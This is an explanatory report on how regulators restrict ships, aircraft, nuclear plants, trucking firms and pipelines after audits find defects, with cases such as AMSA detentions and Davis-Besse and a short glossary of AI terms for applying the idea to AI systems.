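# Operating restrictions after a safety audit finds a defect

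## What it means to restrict a system until a defect is fixed

An operating restriction limits whether, where, how much or for whom a system may run, and stays in force until the operator meets stated conditions. Regulators of ships, aircraft, railways, pipelines, dams and nuclear plants use such restrictions when a defect makes normal operation too dangerous but the operator can still repair it. A restriction may stop the system completely, or only slow it down, lighten its load or keep it away from people. The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) when an examination finds a fault in a system that many people already use.

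Shipping has some of the plainest cases. On 7 December 2016 the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) detained a bulk carrier at Groote Eylandt, an island off Australia's north coast where ships load manganese ore. All three auxiliary engines, which supply the ship's electricity, and both main air compressors were out of operation. Large marine diesels start on compressed air, so the crew could start neither the main engine nor the auxiliaries. The air conditioning had no power, and the food in the cold room had gone 24 hours without cooling. AMSA also recorded that the ship's planned maintenance system was not in use on board. It lifted the detention after seven days, one hour and 45 minutes, once the deficiencies were repaired and the ship's safety management had undergone an additional external audit.

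An audit is a planned examination of a system or its operator against stated requirements, by a regulator or an independent party. A finding is a recorded failure to meet a requirement, or a recorded hazard, with the evidence for it. In shipping it is called a deficiency. At Groote Eylandt, the dead engines were one finding, the neglected maintenance system was another, and the detention was the operating restriction. Repair removes the defect, and verification is the check that it is gone. Verification is independent when someone other than the repairer does it. Lifting is the regulator's decision to ease or remove the restriction, and the lifting condition is what the operator must show before that happens.

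The ship was one of 13 foreign vessels that AMSA detained that month, out of 236 inspected. The shortest detention lasted an hour and a half (defective fire dampers, at Esperance) and the longest a little over seven days (broken pilot lines in a carbon dioxide fire-extinguishing system, at Townsville). In nine of the 13 cases, AMSA required only repairs before lifting the detention. In the other four, it had recorded a serious failure of safety management and also required the extra audit. The audit makes sense because a repair shows that a compressor works now, but is rather poor evidence that anyone will maintain it.

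### How a port detains a ship

A ship's flag State, the country that registers it, has primary responsibility for its condition. Inspection by the country whose port the ship visits, known as port State control, is a backup. *Port State Control*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls it a "second line of defence". The inspecting officer normally starts with the ship's certificates and other documents. A more detailed inspection follows if there are clear grounds to believe that the ship does not match its papers or that the crew do not know essential procedures.

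Most findings do not lead to detention. AMSA's *2025 Annual Inspections Report* (2026) reports 2,768 initial inspections of foreign ships in 2025. Inspectors recorded 7,561 deficiencies, of which 187, about one in forty, were serious enough to detain a ship. They detained ships 133 times. AMSA follows the IMO definition of detention, which is an intervention to ensure that a ship does not sail until it can do so without danger to the ship or the people on board, or an unreasonable threat to the marine environment, whether or not this affects the ship's schedule.

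Under a more practical test, the officer should detain a ship if its deficiencies are serious enough to merit returning before it sails to check that they have been fixed. AMSA applies this test, and it also appears in *Detention and Action Taken* (2026), guidelines from the Paris MoU, the group of maritime authorities that coordinates port inspections in Europe and the north Atlantic. So the need for verification is part of what defines the restriction. The Paris MoU prefers a second visit but does not insist on one in every case.

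A finding can concern how people operate or manage a system as well as its physical condition. The Panama Maritime Authority's *Procedure for Port State Control (PSC), 2025 amendments* (2026), a circular on the procedures that IMO adopted in December 2025, warns shipowners that a port may detain a ship whose crew cannot show that they know how to operate its safety or environmental equipment, even if the equipment works. In AMSA's figures for 2025, safety management failures were the largest group of detainable deficiencies, at 50 of the 187.

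After a port detains a ship, the flag State also takes action. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Port State Control Detentions* (2026) tells companies with Bahamian ships to report any detention immediately and to invite aboard the classification society, the private body that surveys the ship and issues its certificates. The company then has 30 days to analyse the root cause. The authority may order its own inspection or audit before the ship leaves port. After a second justified detention within 24 months, it audits both the ship and the company's operations ashore. After a third, it considers whether to keep the ship on its register.

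The port cannot repair every defect. The Paris MoU lets an officer release a detained ship to sail to an agreed repair port, or accept a temporary repair with a date for the permanent one. It also allows interim measures, which are safeguards that lower the risk while the defect remains. In its example, the crew of a ship with a faulty fire detection system keep watch in the engine room until the system works again.

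Longer repairs call for a corrective action plan, in which the operator sets out in writing how it will remove the defect and its cause, by what dates, and what evidence it will supply. Operators do not always complete these plans. AMSA's *Container ship 90-day ban for serious maintenance defects* describes the Big Lilly, on which inspectors found 23 serious deficiencies in May, seven of them grounds for detention. The operator agreed to a plan but did not adequately carry out all of it. AMSA detained the ship again in Melbourne later that year over problems with its cargo hatches, main engine and safety equipment, and then banned it from Australian ports for 90 days.

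### Fines, deadlines, recalls and bans

Regulators have other tools, and it is easy to confuse them with a restriction because they often arrive together.

A fine punishes something that has already happened, and an operator can pay it and keep running the system with the same defect. A restriction applies only until the defect is fixed. In principle it is not a punishment, so if the repair takes two hours, the restriction lasts two hours. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has a rule like this for unseaworthy ships that threaten the marine environment. The port State must, as far as practicable, prevent such a ship from sailing, and must let it continue immediately once the causes of the violation are removed.

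A repair deadline lets full operation continue until the deadline. Under the Paris MoU's guidelines, an officer can give the master up to 14 days to deal with a deficiency that is not urgent, and the ship trades as usual during that time. An intermediate instruction, "to be rectified before departure", sounds like a detention but is weaker. The master must have the defect repaired before sailing, but no officer has to check the repair at that port.

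In a recall, the maker takes back products it has already supplied, or repairs or replaces them where they are, and success depends on reaching all the owners. A restriction applies to whoever runs the system. The two can work together, as when a regulator forbids the use of a product until its owner has had the recall repair done.

A permanent ban has no lifting condition, because no repair would end it. Bans in shipping more often end after a fixed period. For example, AMSA detained the bulk carrier Movers 3 in Queensland on 4 March 2021 over missed surveys and appalling living conditions, and released it on 29 April with new ballast tank vents and up-to-date surveys. It then immediately barred the ship from Australian waters for 18 months, as Seatrade Maritime reported in *Australia bans Aswan Shipping bulker Movers 3 for 18 months*. The detention ended because the ship had met the conditions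 for release, whereas AMSA reserves bans for ships with repeated detentions or a poor record, and for operators whose performance worries it. It rarely uses this power, and banned no ships in 2025.

### Audits, inspections and investigations

The detention at Groote Eylandt began with an inspection, and the audit came at the end. An inspection checks the condition of a particular thing on a particular day. A ship gets a routine inspection because it is due or because its risk score is high. In Australia, foreign ships become eligible every six months, and AMSA chooses which to board partly by the estimated likelihood of a casualty or detention.

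An audit examines the arrangements that should have prevented a defect. The Bahamas Maritime Authority tells auditors who visit a detained ship to take account of every deficiency the port found, and to identify any specific failure of the safety management system that may have caused them. Audits can also cover the people and organisations that inspect ships. In 2025 AMSA audited five classification societies and carried out 48 audits of individual marine surveyors. Thirty-three of the 48 led the surveyor to take corrective action, and one led to a formal measure against the surveyor, which could have been anything from a counselling letter to the loss of accreditation.

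An accident investigation begins with an event and works back to its causes. It can find defects only after something has gone wrong, which is its great disadvantage, but the evidence tends to be hard to dispute.

All three can lead to a restriction, and a regulator doesn't have to wait for an investigation to finish. The bulk carrier Swift Hangzhou reported engine trouble within hours of leaving Gladstone for South Korea on 31 January 2026. AMSA put a casualty officer aboard to inspect the engine, monitored the ship for most of February, and detained it as unseaworthy once it was secure at anchor, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australia Detains Bulker After 24 Day Response to Engine Problem* (2026). A complaint can be enough to start the process. Baird Maritime's *Foreign-flagged bulk carrier banned from Australian ports due to wage nonpayments* (2026) reports that AMSA boarded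 the Ocean Bright in Newcastle after a complaint about unpaid crew and found that eight seafarers were owed US$46,334. AMSA detained the ship and banned it for six months.

### Why regulators use restrictions, and the two ways to get them wrong

The first reason for a restriction is that the chance of an accident grows with each voyage made before the repair. Suppose a defect creates a probability *p* of a serious accident on each voyage, and the ship makes *n* voyages before it is repaired. If the voyages are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an invented figure of one in 200 for *p*, the chance over ten voyages is almost 5%. A repair deadline doesn't change *p*, but it limits *n* to the voyages the ship can make before that date. Detaining the ship reduces *n* to zero. A partial restriction lowers *p* or limits the damage if an accident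 happens. For instance, when the inert gas system on a tanker fails, a port officer can stop the cargo work without detaining the ship.

The second reason is that detaining a ship gives its operator an incentive to repair it quickly, which a fine does not. An idle ship costs money every day until the operator makes the repair. The strength of this incentive varies a good deal. Six of the 13 ships in AMSA's December 2016 list left no later than planned, including one at Townsville that was detained for more than seven days, because the repairs fitted into port stays that were already planned.

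The Groote Eylandt case is slightly unusual. The ship could not start its engines, so it could not have left even without a detention order, and going by AMSA's figures, its scheduled departure had passed about two hours before the detention began. The detention changed who would decide whether the ship was fit to leave, and on what evidence.

A regulator can err by letting a dangerous system run or by stopping a safe one. IMO recognises both errors, and tells port States to make all possible efforts to avoid unduly detaining or delaying a ship. An officer who detains ships on weaker evidence will catch more dangerous ones but also hold up more sound ones, and only better evidence reduces both errors. Wrongful detentions are easier to notice, because the owner of a sound ship stuck in port will complain the same day. When an officer wrongly lets a dangerous ship sail, it usually arrives anyway,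 so nobody learns of the mistake.

This makes it hard to tell from the outside how well a regulator is doing. Between 2024 and 2025, AMSA's detention rate for foreign ships fell from 5.9% to 4.8% of inspections, which it attributes to better compliance and more effective targeting. Its rate for domestic commercial vessels rose from 3.34% to 4.07%, which it also attributes to better targeting. Both explanations may be right, but if either a rise or a fall can reflect an improvement, the rate alone is weak evidence of either error.

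### Terms for AI systems

In AI, a model is the trained program at the centre of a system. It consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the program produces useful outputs. The developer is the company or group that trains the model. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether for the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff. A safeguard is a measure that stops the system from producing or doing something harmful. One example is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, a class that laws usually define by the amount of computing used in training.

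A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it, alter it or remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can limit or switch off access for everyone. Once people have downloaded open weights, an order to the developer does not affect their copies.

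## Deciding whether a finding calls for a restriction

Port inspectors detain ships over only a small share of the deficiencies they record. Inspectors in other industries also record many findings, and someone has to decide which few justify stopping or limiting the system while the operator repairs it. Most regulators have a written grading scheme for this, so that two inspectors who see the same defect are more likely to reach the same decision. The schemes look quite different but rest on much the same considerations.

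### What regulators weigh

Severity is how bad an accident could be, and likelihood is how probable it is while the defect remains. A decision to restrict operations should consider both. A ruptured reactor vessel would be a catastrophe, but a defect that makes a rupture very slightly more likely may not justify closing the plant. The number of people exposed also matters, so the same worn brakes are a bigger problem on a full coach than on a lorry carrying gravel.

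Imminence is how soon the accident could happen. A crack that is certain to cause a failure in ten years can be repaired at the next planned stop, but one that might give way tonight needs immediate action. The remaining safety margin is how far the system is from an accident. A plant that has lost one of its four barriers against a release has more margin than a plant that has lost three, even though neither has leaked. Interim measures can restore part of the margin, and if a good one is available, a regulator may not need to impose a restriction.

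Confidence in the evidence varies widely, since an inspector may have a photograph of a hole or only an inference from holes in similar plants. Repeated failure matters because a regulator that sets a repair deadline is trusting the operator to do the work, and an operator's earlier missed deadlines are a reason not to trust it.

These considerations often conflict. The hardest cases combine a very severe possible accident with thin evidence that it is on its way.

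### Two levels of finding in aviation

European aviation rules sort findings into two levels, and the United Kingdom kept these rules when it left the European Union. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *M.A.905 Findings*, which covers aircraft airworthiness, defines a level 1 finding as a significant non-compliance that lowers the safety standard and seriously endangers flight safety. A level 2 finding is a non-compliance that may lower the standard and may endanger flight safety. The levels therefore differ in severity and in how sure the inspector is of the danger.

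The CAA's *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions* requires the authority to act immediately after a level 1 finding to prohibit or limit the activities of an airline or other air operator, though the authority can choose how much to restrict. If appropriate, it must also revoke, limit or suspend the operator's certificate. These limits last until the operator has corrected the problem. Under the CAA's *T.B.202 Findings*, which covers certain foreign-registered aircraft, the operator must correct a level 1 finding before the aircraft flies again.

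For a level 2 finding, the authority initially gives the operator no more than three months to fix the defect. It can extend this period if the operator has a satisfactory corrective action plan, as the CAA's *CAO.B.060 Findings* provides for one class of airworthiness organisation. If an air operator offers no acceptable plan or misses the agreed date, the authority raises the finding to level 1 and must impose a restriction.

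Under the rule, an operator's failure to repair a defect by the promised deadline is sufficient grounds for a restriction, even though the defect alone did not justify one. The defect may be no more dangerous after the deadline than before, but the authority now knows that the operator did not keep its promise.

### Prohibition and improvement notices in British workplaces

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety at work in Great Britain, and its inspectors can serve two kinds of notice. An improvement notice requires an employer to fix a breach of the law by a set date. A prohibition notice stops an activity. According to *Enforcement action*, by the law firm Birkett Long, the legal test for prohibition is whether the inspector believes that the activity involves, or would involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The inspector does not have to find a breach of the law,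 which makes sense because a machine can be about to seriously injure someone even if nobody has broken a rule.

Inspectors use HSE's published *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* to help them choose between the notices. After settling priorities, the inspector assesses the actual risk of serious injury and deals with any serious risk. The inspector then compares the actual risk with a benchmark, the risk that would remain if the employer did what the law requires. HSE calls this step gap analysis. The inspector uses the size of the gap to form an initial expectation about enforcement, which may include prosecution.

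In one hypothetical workshop, a metal press has run all morning without its guard. The inspector prohibits its use at once and can find out later how the guard came off. In another, the press has its guard, but the workshop has no system for checking it. The risk today may be small, but the workshop falls far enough short of good practice to justify an improvement notice.

HSE's *Types of notice* lists the degree of risk and whether relevant benchmark standards exist among the factors that inspectors consider. A published standard makes it much easier to measure how far conditions fall short, and without one the inspector has to argue about what good practice would be. HSE's *The Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* describes the model as a guide and "not a strict set of rules", so inspectors do not have to follow its result.

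### Shutting in an offshore platform

The US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which inspects offshore oil and gas facilities, gives its inspectors less discretion. BSEE's *Incidents of Noncompliance (INCs)* describes three responses to a violation. A warning identifies something for the operator to correct. A component shut-in bars use of the faulty equipment until the operator has corrected the violation, and a facility shut-in closes the whole facility until then.

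Inspectors work from a long checklist of potential violations that gives the allowed responses to each. One example is BOEMRE's *National Office PINC List*, an older edition from the agency that preceded BSEE. Where an entry allows more than one response, it also gives the criteria for choosing between them. Inspectors order a facility shut-in when there is an immediate danger to the whole facility or the people on it, and the crew cannot stop the faulty part alone without affecting the safety of the rest.

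A checklist like this should make inspectors more consistent, but it can contain only hazards that somebody has already thought of. BSEE partly makes up for this by reviewing violations together for signs of a repeated or systematic failure to deal with process safety, even if each one led only to a warning. One possible follow-up is a fine.

### Colour grades for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades a finding by how much the defect increased the plant's core damage frequency, which is the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged. Engineers calculate each plant's normal frequency from a model of how its equipment could fail. The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), in force since 18 May 2026.

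| Grade | Added core damage frequency, per year | Meaning for the safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 in 1,000,000 or less | Safety objectives fully met |
| White | Over 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Minimal reduction |
| Yellow | Over 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Significant reduction |
| Red | Over 1 in 10,000 | Possibly an unacceptable loss |

A parallel set of thresholds, each ten times stricter, applies to the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material.

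An invented example shows how the arithmetic runs. Suppose that a failed back-up pump raises a plant's core damage frequency from 2 in 100,000 per year to 14 in 100,000, and that the pump is out of action for a time *T*, measured in years. The added frequency, averaged over the year, is

(14 − 2) × 10<sup>−5</sup> × *T*.

If the pump was out for 30 days, *T* is 30/365 and the result is 9.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, just inside the White range. At 31 days the result is 1.02 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, and the finding is Yellow. The NRC counts repair time as part of *T*, so a one-day delay in the repair could change the grade, even though nobody knows these frequencies that precisely.

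The grade measures added risk, whether or not any harm resulted. While one plant was shut down for an outage, operators lost the system that cools the fuel but restored it well before the water could boil. The NRC acknowledged that the loss had no actual safety consequence. It still gave the finding a preliminary grade of "Greater Than Green" because the loss came early in the outage, when no automatic system was available to inject water and the containment was not functional.

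An inspector makes the first assessment. If the finding looks worse than Green, a panel of managers sets a preliminary grade, and the company can respond in writing or at a public conference before the grade becomes final. The NRC's goal is to finish within 255 days. When the numbers are weak, the NRC (2019) has its staff rule out colours using reasonably conservative assumptions, such as that operators would do little or nothing to recover. If the company cannot supply better information in a reasonable time, the panel decides using the information it has.

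Under a companion chapter of its manual (NRC, 2026), the NRC may consider a shutdown order after one Red finding or two Yellows, but it does not have to issue one. A White finding normally brings an extra inspection. One Yellow brings a broader inspection, and the NRC makes its own assessment of how far the problem extends. Two Yellows or one Red bring the most thorough inspection and a letter listing what the company must do to return to normal oversight.

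The order becomes mandatory only when the NRC judges a company's performance unacceptable, meaning the NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will operate safely. Its examples of unacceptable performance include several serious violations and a pattern of management failing to stop earlier problems from recurring. A single bad defect therefore leads to scrutiny but does not by itself oblige the NRC to close the plant. Separately, the technical specifications in each plant's licence require the operator to shut down if certain equipment is out of service for too long.

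The scheme has become somewhat more lenient for less serious findings. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) traces the changes to an executive order directing the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC rewrote the test that separates minor problems from Green findings, but did not change how it evaluates anything worse than Green. It also revised the entry criteria for the categories of closer oversight, so that two White findings in the same area of safety now leave a plant in the mildest of these categories (NRC notice, 2026). Davies' *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (2026) reported only five of the country's 95 operating reactors in that category for 2025.

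The colours depend on a numerical model of how the system fails, which few industries have and AI developers lack. They also apply only to defects caused by the company's deficient performance, so a part that deteriorates in a way nobody could have expected gets no colour.

### A clock for new trucking companies

The schemes so far require a regulator to decide to restrict, but under US rules for new trucking companies, a failed audit leads to a restriction unless the company acts. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) audits each new company's records within its first 12 months, according to FMCSA's *Safety Audits*. Since the rule that introduced FMCSA's *New Entrant Safety Assurance Process* (2008), breaking any one of 16 basic regulations has meant automatically failing the audit.

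The agency then has up to 45 days to send a notice that it will revoke the company's registration and place its operations out of service unless the company fixes its safety management. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What happens after completion of the safety audit?*, most companies have 60 days from the date of the notice to show acceptable corrective action, and companies that carry passengers or hazardous materials have 45. If they don't, the out-of-service order takes effect the next day, on day 61 or day 46. A company that refuses the audit has ten days to agree to it, under the same code's *New entrant refusal to permit safety audit*.

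The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety audit* (2008) allows an extension of up to 60 days for a company that is making a good faith effort. Passenger and hazardous-materials companies can get only ten more days, and only if they have already sent evidence of repair and the agency needs time to assess it. If every period runs to its maximum, an ordinary company can keep driving for 165 days after failing its audit. A coach company can keep driving for 100 days, which still seems rather long for a firm without adequate basic safety controls.

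### Davis-Besse, from warning to restart

In late 2001, the NRC had to decide whether to order a shutdown of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant is a pressurised water reactor, and the water that cools its fuel contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes carbon steel if it leaks. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the reactor vessel head, a six-inch-thick, 80-ton steel cap bolted to the top of the vessel.

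After nozzles at another plant turned out to be cracked, the NRC sent a bulletin in August 2001 asking the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe not to. A proper inspection meant shutting down the reactor. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the bulletin as a request. In Ideastream Public Media's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), an NRC official likewise disputed a critic's view that it had been a regulatory requirement.

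The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut the plant down for refuelling. NRC staff were not persuaded at first. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, they concluded in September that the plant failed four of the five safety principles they applied, and in mid-November they finalised a shutdown order and took it to the Commission. GAO gives less detail but also reports that staff initially thought several safety factors were not met and drafted an order. By then, cracks had appeared at every other US plant of the same kind, according to another NIRS document.

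The NRC never issued the order. It agreed to let FirstEnergy run the reactor until 16 February 2002, about halfway between the two dates, and staff wrote that "sufficient information is available to justify operation" until then. FirstEnergy had supplied evidence that the reactor was safe, and the NRC had estimated the risk itself.

GAO found several problems with how the NRC reached this decision. The agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so staff used the guidance for licence amendments, and did not always follow it. They gave no rationale for the decision for more than a year. The NRC also had not analysed the uncertainty in its risk estimate. Three professors of nuclear engineering who reviewed the estimate for GAO thought the uncertainty would have been large enough to make the figure of questionable value. Although the estimate understated the risk, it still exceeded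 the level that the NRC generally accepts.

FirstEnergy shut the plant down on the agreed day. On 7 March it found a pineapple-sized cavity in the vessel head. Boric acid from the cracked nozzles had eaten through the steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold pressure. The lining was bulging slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the back-up systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

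The corrosion had developed over years. NEI Magazine reported that an NRC inspection team found evidence of it dating from 1998 at the latest, and found that the company had missed several opportunities to notice it. In Ideastream Public Media's *Davis-Besse Documentary* (2002), an NRC official recalled that the boric acid on the head was so hard that staff broke it off with crowbars.

The NRC also missed opportunities. Its inspectors at the plant knew that there was boric acid on the vessel head and that it was clogging air monitors, and in 2000 one of them saw an image of the rust and deposits. They did not recognise what these signs could mean, so they did not fully report them. At the time, the NRC rated the company a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) quotes the NRC's head of reactor regulation as saying of the result that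 "we found out something that we didn't suspect".

In a report on 30 December 2002, the NRC's internal inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely because they were concerned about the financial effect of a shutdown on FirstEnergy, according to the engineering trade magazine ENR. The NRC's chairman replied for the whole Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted one of the inspector general's five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The Commission held that staff had prepared the order and then judged it unnecessary.

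The inspector general's second inquiry examined the plant's refuelling outage in April 2000, and the NRC resisted it less than the first. Bell (2004) notes in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that the NRC, in its reply, described its own work during that outage as evidence of "an institutional failure".

Restarting the plant took just over two years. On 13 March 2002 the NRC told FirstEnergy by letter that the plant could not restart without NRC approval. It set up a special panel to oversee the repairs and judge whether the plant was ready (NRC, *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002*), and from April the panel held monthly public meetings in a nearby town. The NRC was still closing items on its restart checklist in December 2003 (NRC, 2003) and approved the restart in March 2004.

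The decision to keep the plant shut did not depend on the colour grades. More than nine months after the discovery, the NRC had still not graded the damage, as NIRS complained at the time. A scheme this slow is useful for setting the level of oversight, but a regulator has to make urgent decisions without it.

### How much evidence is enough

The evidence a regulator needs depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *q* be the probability that a suspected defect is real and dangerous. Let *L* be the harm to expect from letting a dangerous system run until its next planned stop, and *C* the cost of stopping a sound one. Stopping is the better choice on average when

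*qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently *q* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Here *L* is the loss from leaving a dangerous system running, and *C* is the cost of stopping a safe one. This comparison leaves out the cost of stopping a dangerous system, which is assumed to need stopping for repair anyway. If *L* and *C* are equal, the regulator should be at least 50% sure that the system is dangerous before restricting it. If *L* is 99 times *C*, a probability of 1% is enough. A good interim measure reduces *L*, so the regulator needs stronger evidence to justify a restriction. Because the ratio of *L* to *C* varies, no single standard of proof would suit both a nuclear plant and a workshop.

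At Davis-Besse, *L* was very large. *C* was moderate because the plant was going to stop by the end of March anyway, and an order would only have brought that forward. For *q*, the NRC had no direct evidence about these nozzles, but it knew of a plausible way for them to fail and had seen it happen at every comparable plant. The case for stopping on 31 December therefore looks strong, even without knowing what was under the boric acid.

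The Commission reasonably objected to judging the decision by the cavity found later. Staff were weighing the risk from cracked nozzles, and nobody at the NRC suspected that the head itself was corroding. The delay also did less damage than its reputation suggests, because the order would have revealed the cavity only about seven weeks earlier, after several years of corrosion. Taking the deposits seriously in the spring of 2000 would have revealed it almost two years earlier. A lower threshold of evidence in November 2001 would have helped a little, but far less than having inspectors who understood what they were looking at.

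But the NRC's decision was poorly justified given what it knew at the time. It had estimated that the risk was above the level it normally accepts, and the only way to get better evidence about the nozzles was to shut the reactor down and inspect them. A regulator that demands good evidence before a shutdown will never have enough if only a shutdown can supply it. If the system could credibly fail and the outcome would be severe, then that should be enough to require a short stop for inspection, which needs much less justification than keeping a plant closed for months.

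The regulator can legitimately consider the cost to the operator, since *C* is in the formula, but it should record how much weight it gave that cost, which the NRC did not do. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC disagreed. The NRC (2004) also objected that GAO's draft did not give a balanced account of the NRC's actions.

The August bulletin required each operator to inspect or justify not inspecting. Part of the trouble was that a poor justification had no automatic consequence. The NRC had to draft an order and be willing to issue it despite the company's resistance. By contrast, a new trucking company that fails its audit must satisfy the regulator by a fixed date or stop running its trucks the next day.

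## Choosing the restriction and its size

Once a finding justifies a restriction, the regulator has to choose its type and severity. Stopping the system is the simplest choice, and usually the right one if the repair is quick. If the repair will take months, people may badly need the fuel, electricity or transport in the meantime. In that case, a partial restriction can sometimes remove most of the danger with much less disruption.

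### What each kind of restriction suits

A full shutdown suits a defect that is dangerous at any level of operation, or one that nobody understands well enough to say what level would be safe. It doesn't always remove the hazard. Reactor fuel still needs cooling after the reactor shuts down, and a dam keeps holding back water until its reservoir is drained.

Reducing the load makes sense when a part is weaker than it should be but still strong enough for lighter work, such as a bridge that can carry cars but no longer lorries. Lowering the speed reduces both the chance of an accident and the damage it would cause. A train's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a train that derails on worn track at half speed has only a quarter of the energy.

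A regulator can also limit where a system runs or who uses it, which helps when the harm depends mainly on who is nearby. For example, an aviation authority may let an airline fly a damaged aircraft to a repair base without passengers. The aircraft is no less likely to crash, but a crash would probably kill fewer people.

A cap on growth suits an operator whose existing output is tolerable but whose standards might slip if it expanded. The US Federal Aviation Administration imposed one on Boeing's 737 MAX production in 2024. A cap does not make the units already in use any safer, so it is a poor choice if those are the dangerous ones.

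Some defects get worse with use, and engineers can predict how they will progress only a short way ahead. For these defects, a regulator can let the operator run the system for a set period, after which the operator must stop and produce new evidence. If the evidence is late or unconvincing, the system stays off.

Added supervision is often both the cheapest and the weakest restriction. It works for faults that give warning and leave time to act, such as a fire that a crew member on watch could smell. It is nearly useless against a pipe that bursts without warning. People are also bad at watching for something that almost never happens.

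### Limiting the right variable

A restriction should limit whatever drives the hazard, even though something else is often easier to limit. For example, fatigue in an aircraft's fuselage comes largely from pressurising the cabin, which happens once per flight. A cap on flying hours would therefore allow much more fatigue at an airline that flies short hops than at one that flies across oceans. A cap on the number of flights would treat the two airlines alike.

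The regulator also needs to know, at least roughly, how steeply the hazard rises with the variable. If the hazard is proportional to the *n*th power of the variable, cutting the variable by 20% leaves 0.8<sup>*n*</sup> of the hazard. The cut removes 20% of the hazard when *n* is 1, 36% when *n* is 2 and 49% when *n* is 3.

### Lowering the pressure in a damaged pipeline

US pipeline rules are unusual in stating how large the restriction should be. Operators send inspection tools through a pipe to measure dents, cracks and metal lost to corrosion. From these measurements, engineers calculate the predicted failure pressure, the pressure at which the pipe would burst at the defect. To get the failure pressure ratio, they divide this by the maximum operating pressure, the highest pressure at which the operator may run the line. At a ratio of 1, the pipe would be expected to burst at its maximum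 operating pressure.

49 CFR 192.933 covers gas transmission lines in places where a failure would do the most harm. A defect is an "immediate repair condition" if the pipe's predicted failure pressure is no more than 1.1 times its maximum allowable operating pressure. As with a trucking company that fails its audit, a rule then determines the restriction. The operator must lower the pressure or shut the line down until it has finished the repair. It can calculate the reduction with an approved formula or run the line at no more than 80% of the pressure at the time it discovered the defect.

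Suppose a line has a maximum pressure of 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi) and is running at it when an inspection gives a predicted failure pressure of 1,100 psi. The ratio is 1.1. If the operator cuts the pressure to 800 psi, the ratio of failure pressure to actual pressure becomes

1,100 / 800 = 1.375.

This restores almost all of the usual margin. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2026), a proposal from the US pipeline safety regulator, gives 1.39 as the ratio below which most lines have less than their intended margin and need a scheduled repair.

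The calculation assumes that the predicted failure pressure of 1,100 psi is correct. In PHMSA's example, the tool could be wrong by 10%, so a predicted failure pressure of 1,390 psi means the true figure could be anywhere from 1,251 to 1,529 psi. The same error on a prediction of 1,100 psi gives a range of 990 to 1,210 psi, and the bottom of that range is below the line's maximum pressure.

A 20% pressure cut gives some protection even if the tool is wrong. If a pipe has just been carrying 1,000 psi without bursting, its true failure pressure was at least that, so cutting to 800 psi gives a starting ratio of failure pressure to operating pressure of at least 1.25. This is a good reason to measure the cut from the line's actual operating pressure. A line with a maximum of 1,000 psi that has run at 800 for years is only known to hold 800. Cutting to 80% of the maximum would leave it at 800,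 while cutting to 80% of its actual pressure would lower it to 640.

Brief pressure surges above the pipeline's setting can also use up this margin, as can corrosion that continues while the operator waits to dig. If the true failure pressure is 1,000 psi, corrosion lowers it by 5%, and a surge carries the line 10% above its new limit of 800 psi, the ratio falls to 950/880, or 1.08. Those two percentages are invented, but PHMSA names surges and further deterioration as reasons for having a margin. The ratio also doesn't account for how many people live beside the pipe. It covers only defects for which engineers can calculate a failure pressure, so the rule treats a cracked dent as an immediate condition regardless of the ratio.

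The restriction can also start late. Under the current rules, an operator normally has up to 180 days after an inspection to establish that a dangerous condition exists, and the duty to cut the pressure starts only then. PHMSA notes that operators usually get a preliminary report from the inspection tool within 60 days and the final one after six to twelve months. It proposes requiring operators to act on immediate conditions as soon as they appear in the preliminary report.

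The rule for pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids is weaker in one important way. eCFR's *Pipeline integrity management in high consequence areas* makes a corroded pipe an immediate repair condition when its predicted failure pressure is below its maximum operating pressure, a ratio of 1 instead of 1.1. If no suitable calculation exists, the operator must cut the pressure by at least 20% from its actual level in the two months before the inspection. But if the operator can calculate the failure pressure, PHMSA says the operating pressure only has to stay below that figure. A pipe with a predicted failure pressure of 950 psi could apparently run at 940 psi, a ratio of 1.01, and still comply.

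The gas rules contain a similar gap. PHMSA says they also let operators divide the predicted failure pressure by 1.1 and run the line at the resulting pressure. For the line with a predicted failure pressure of 1,100 psi, that gives 1,000 psi, which is no reduction.

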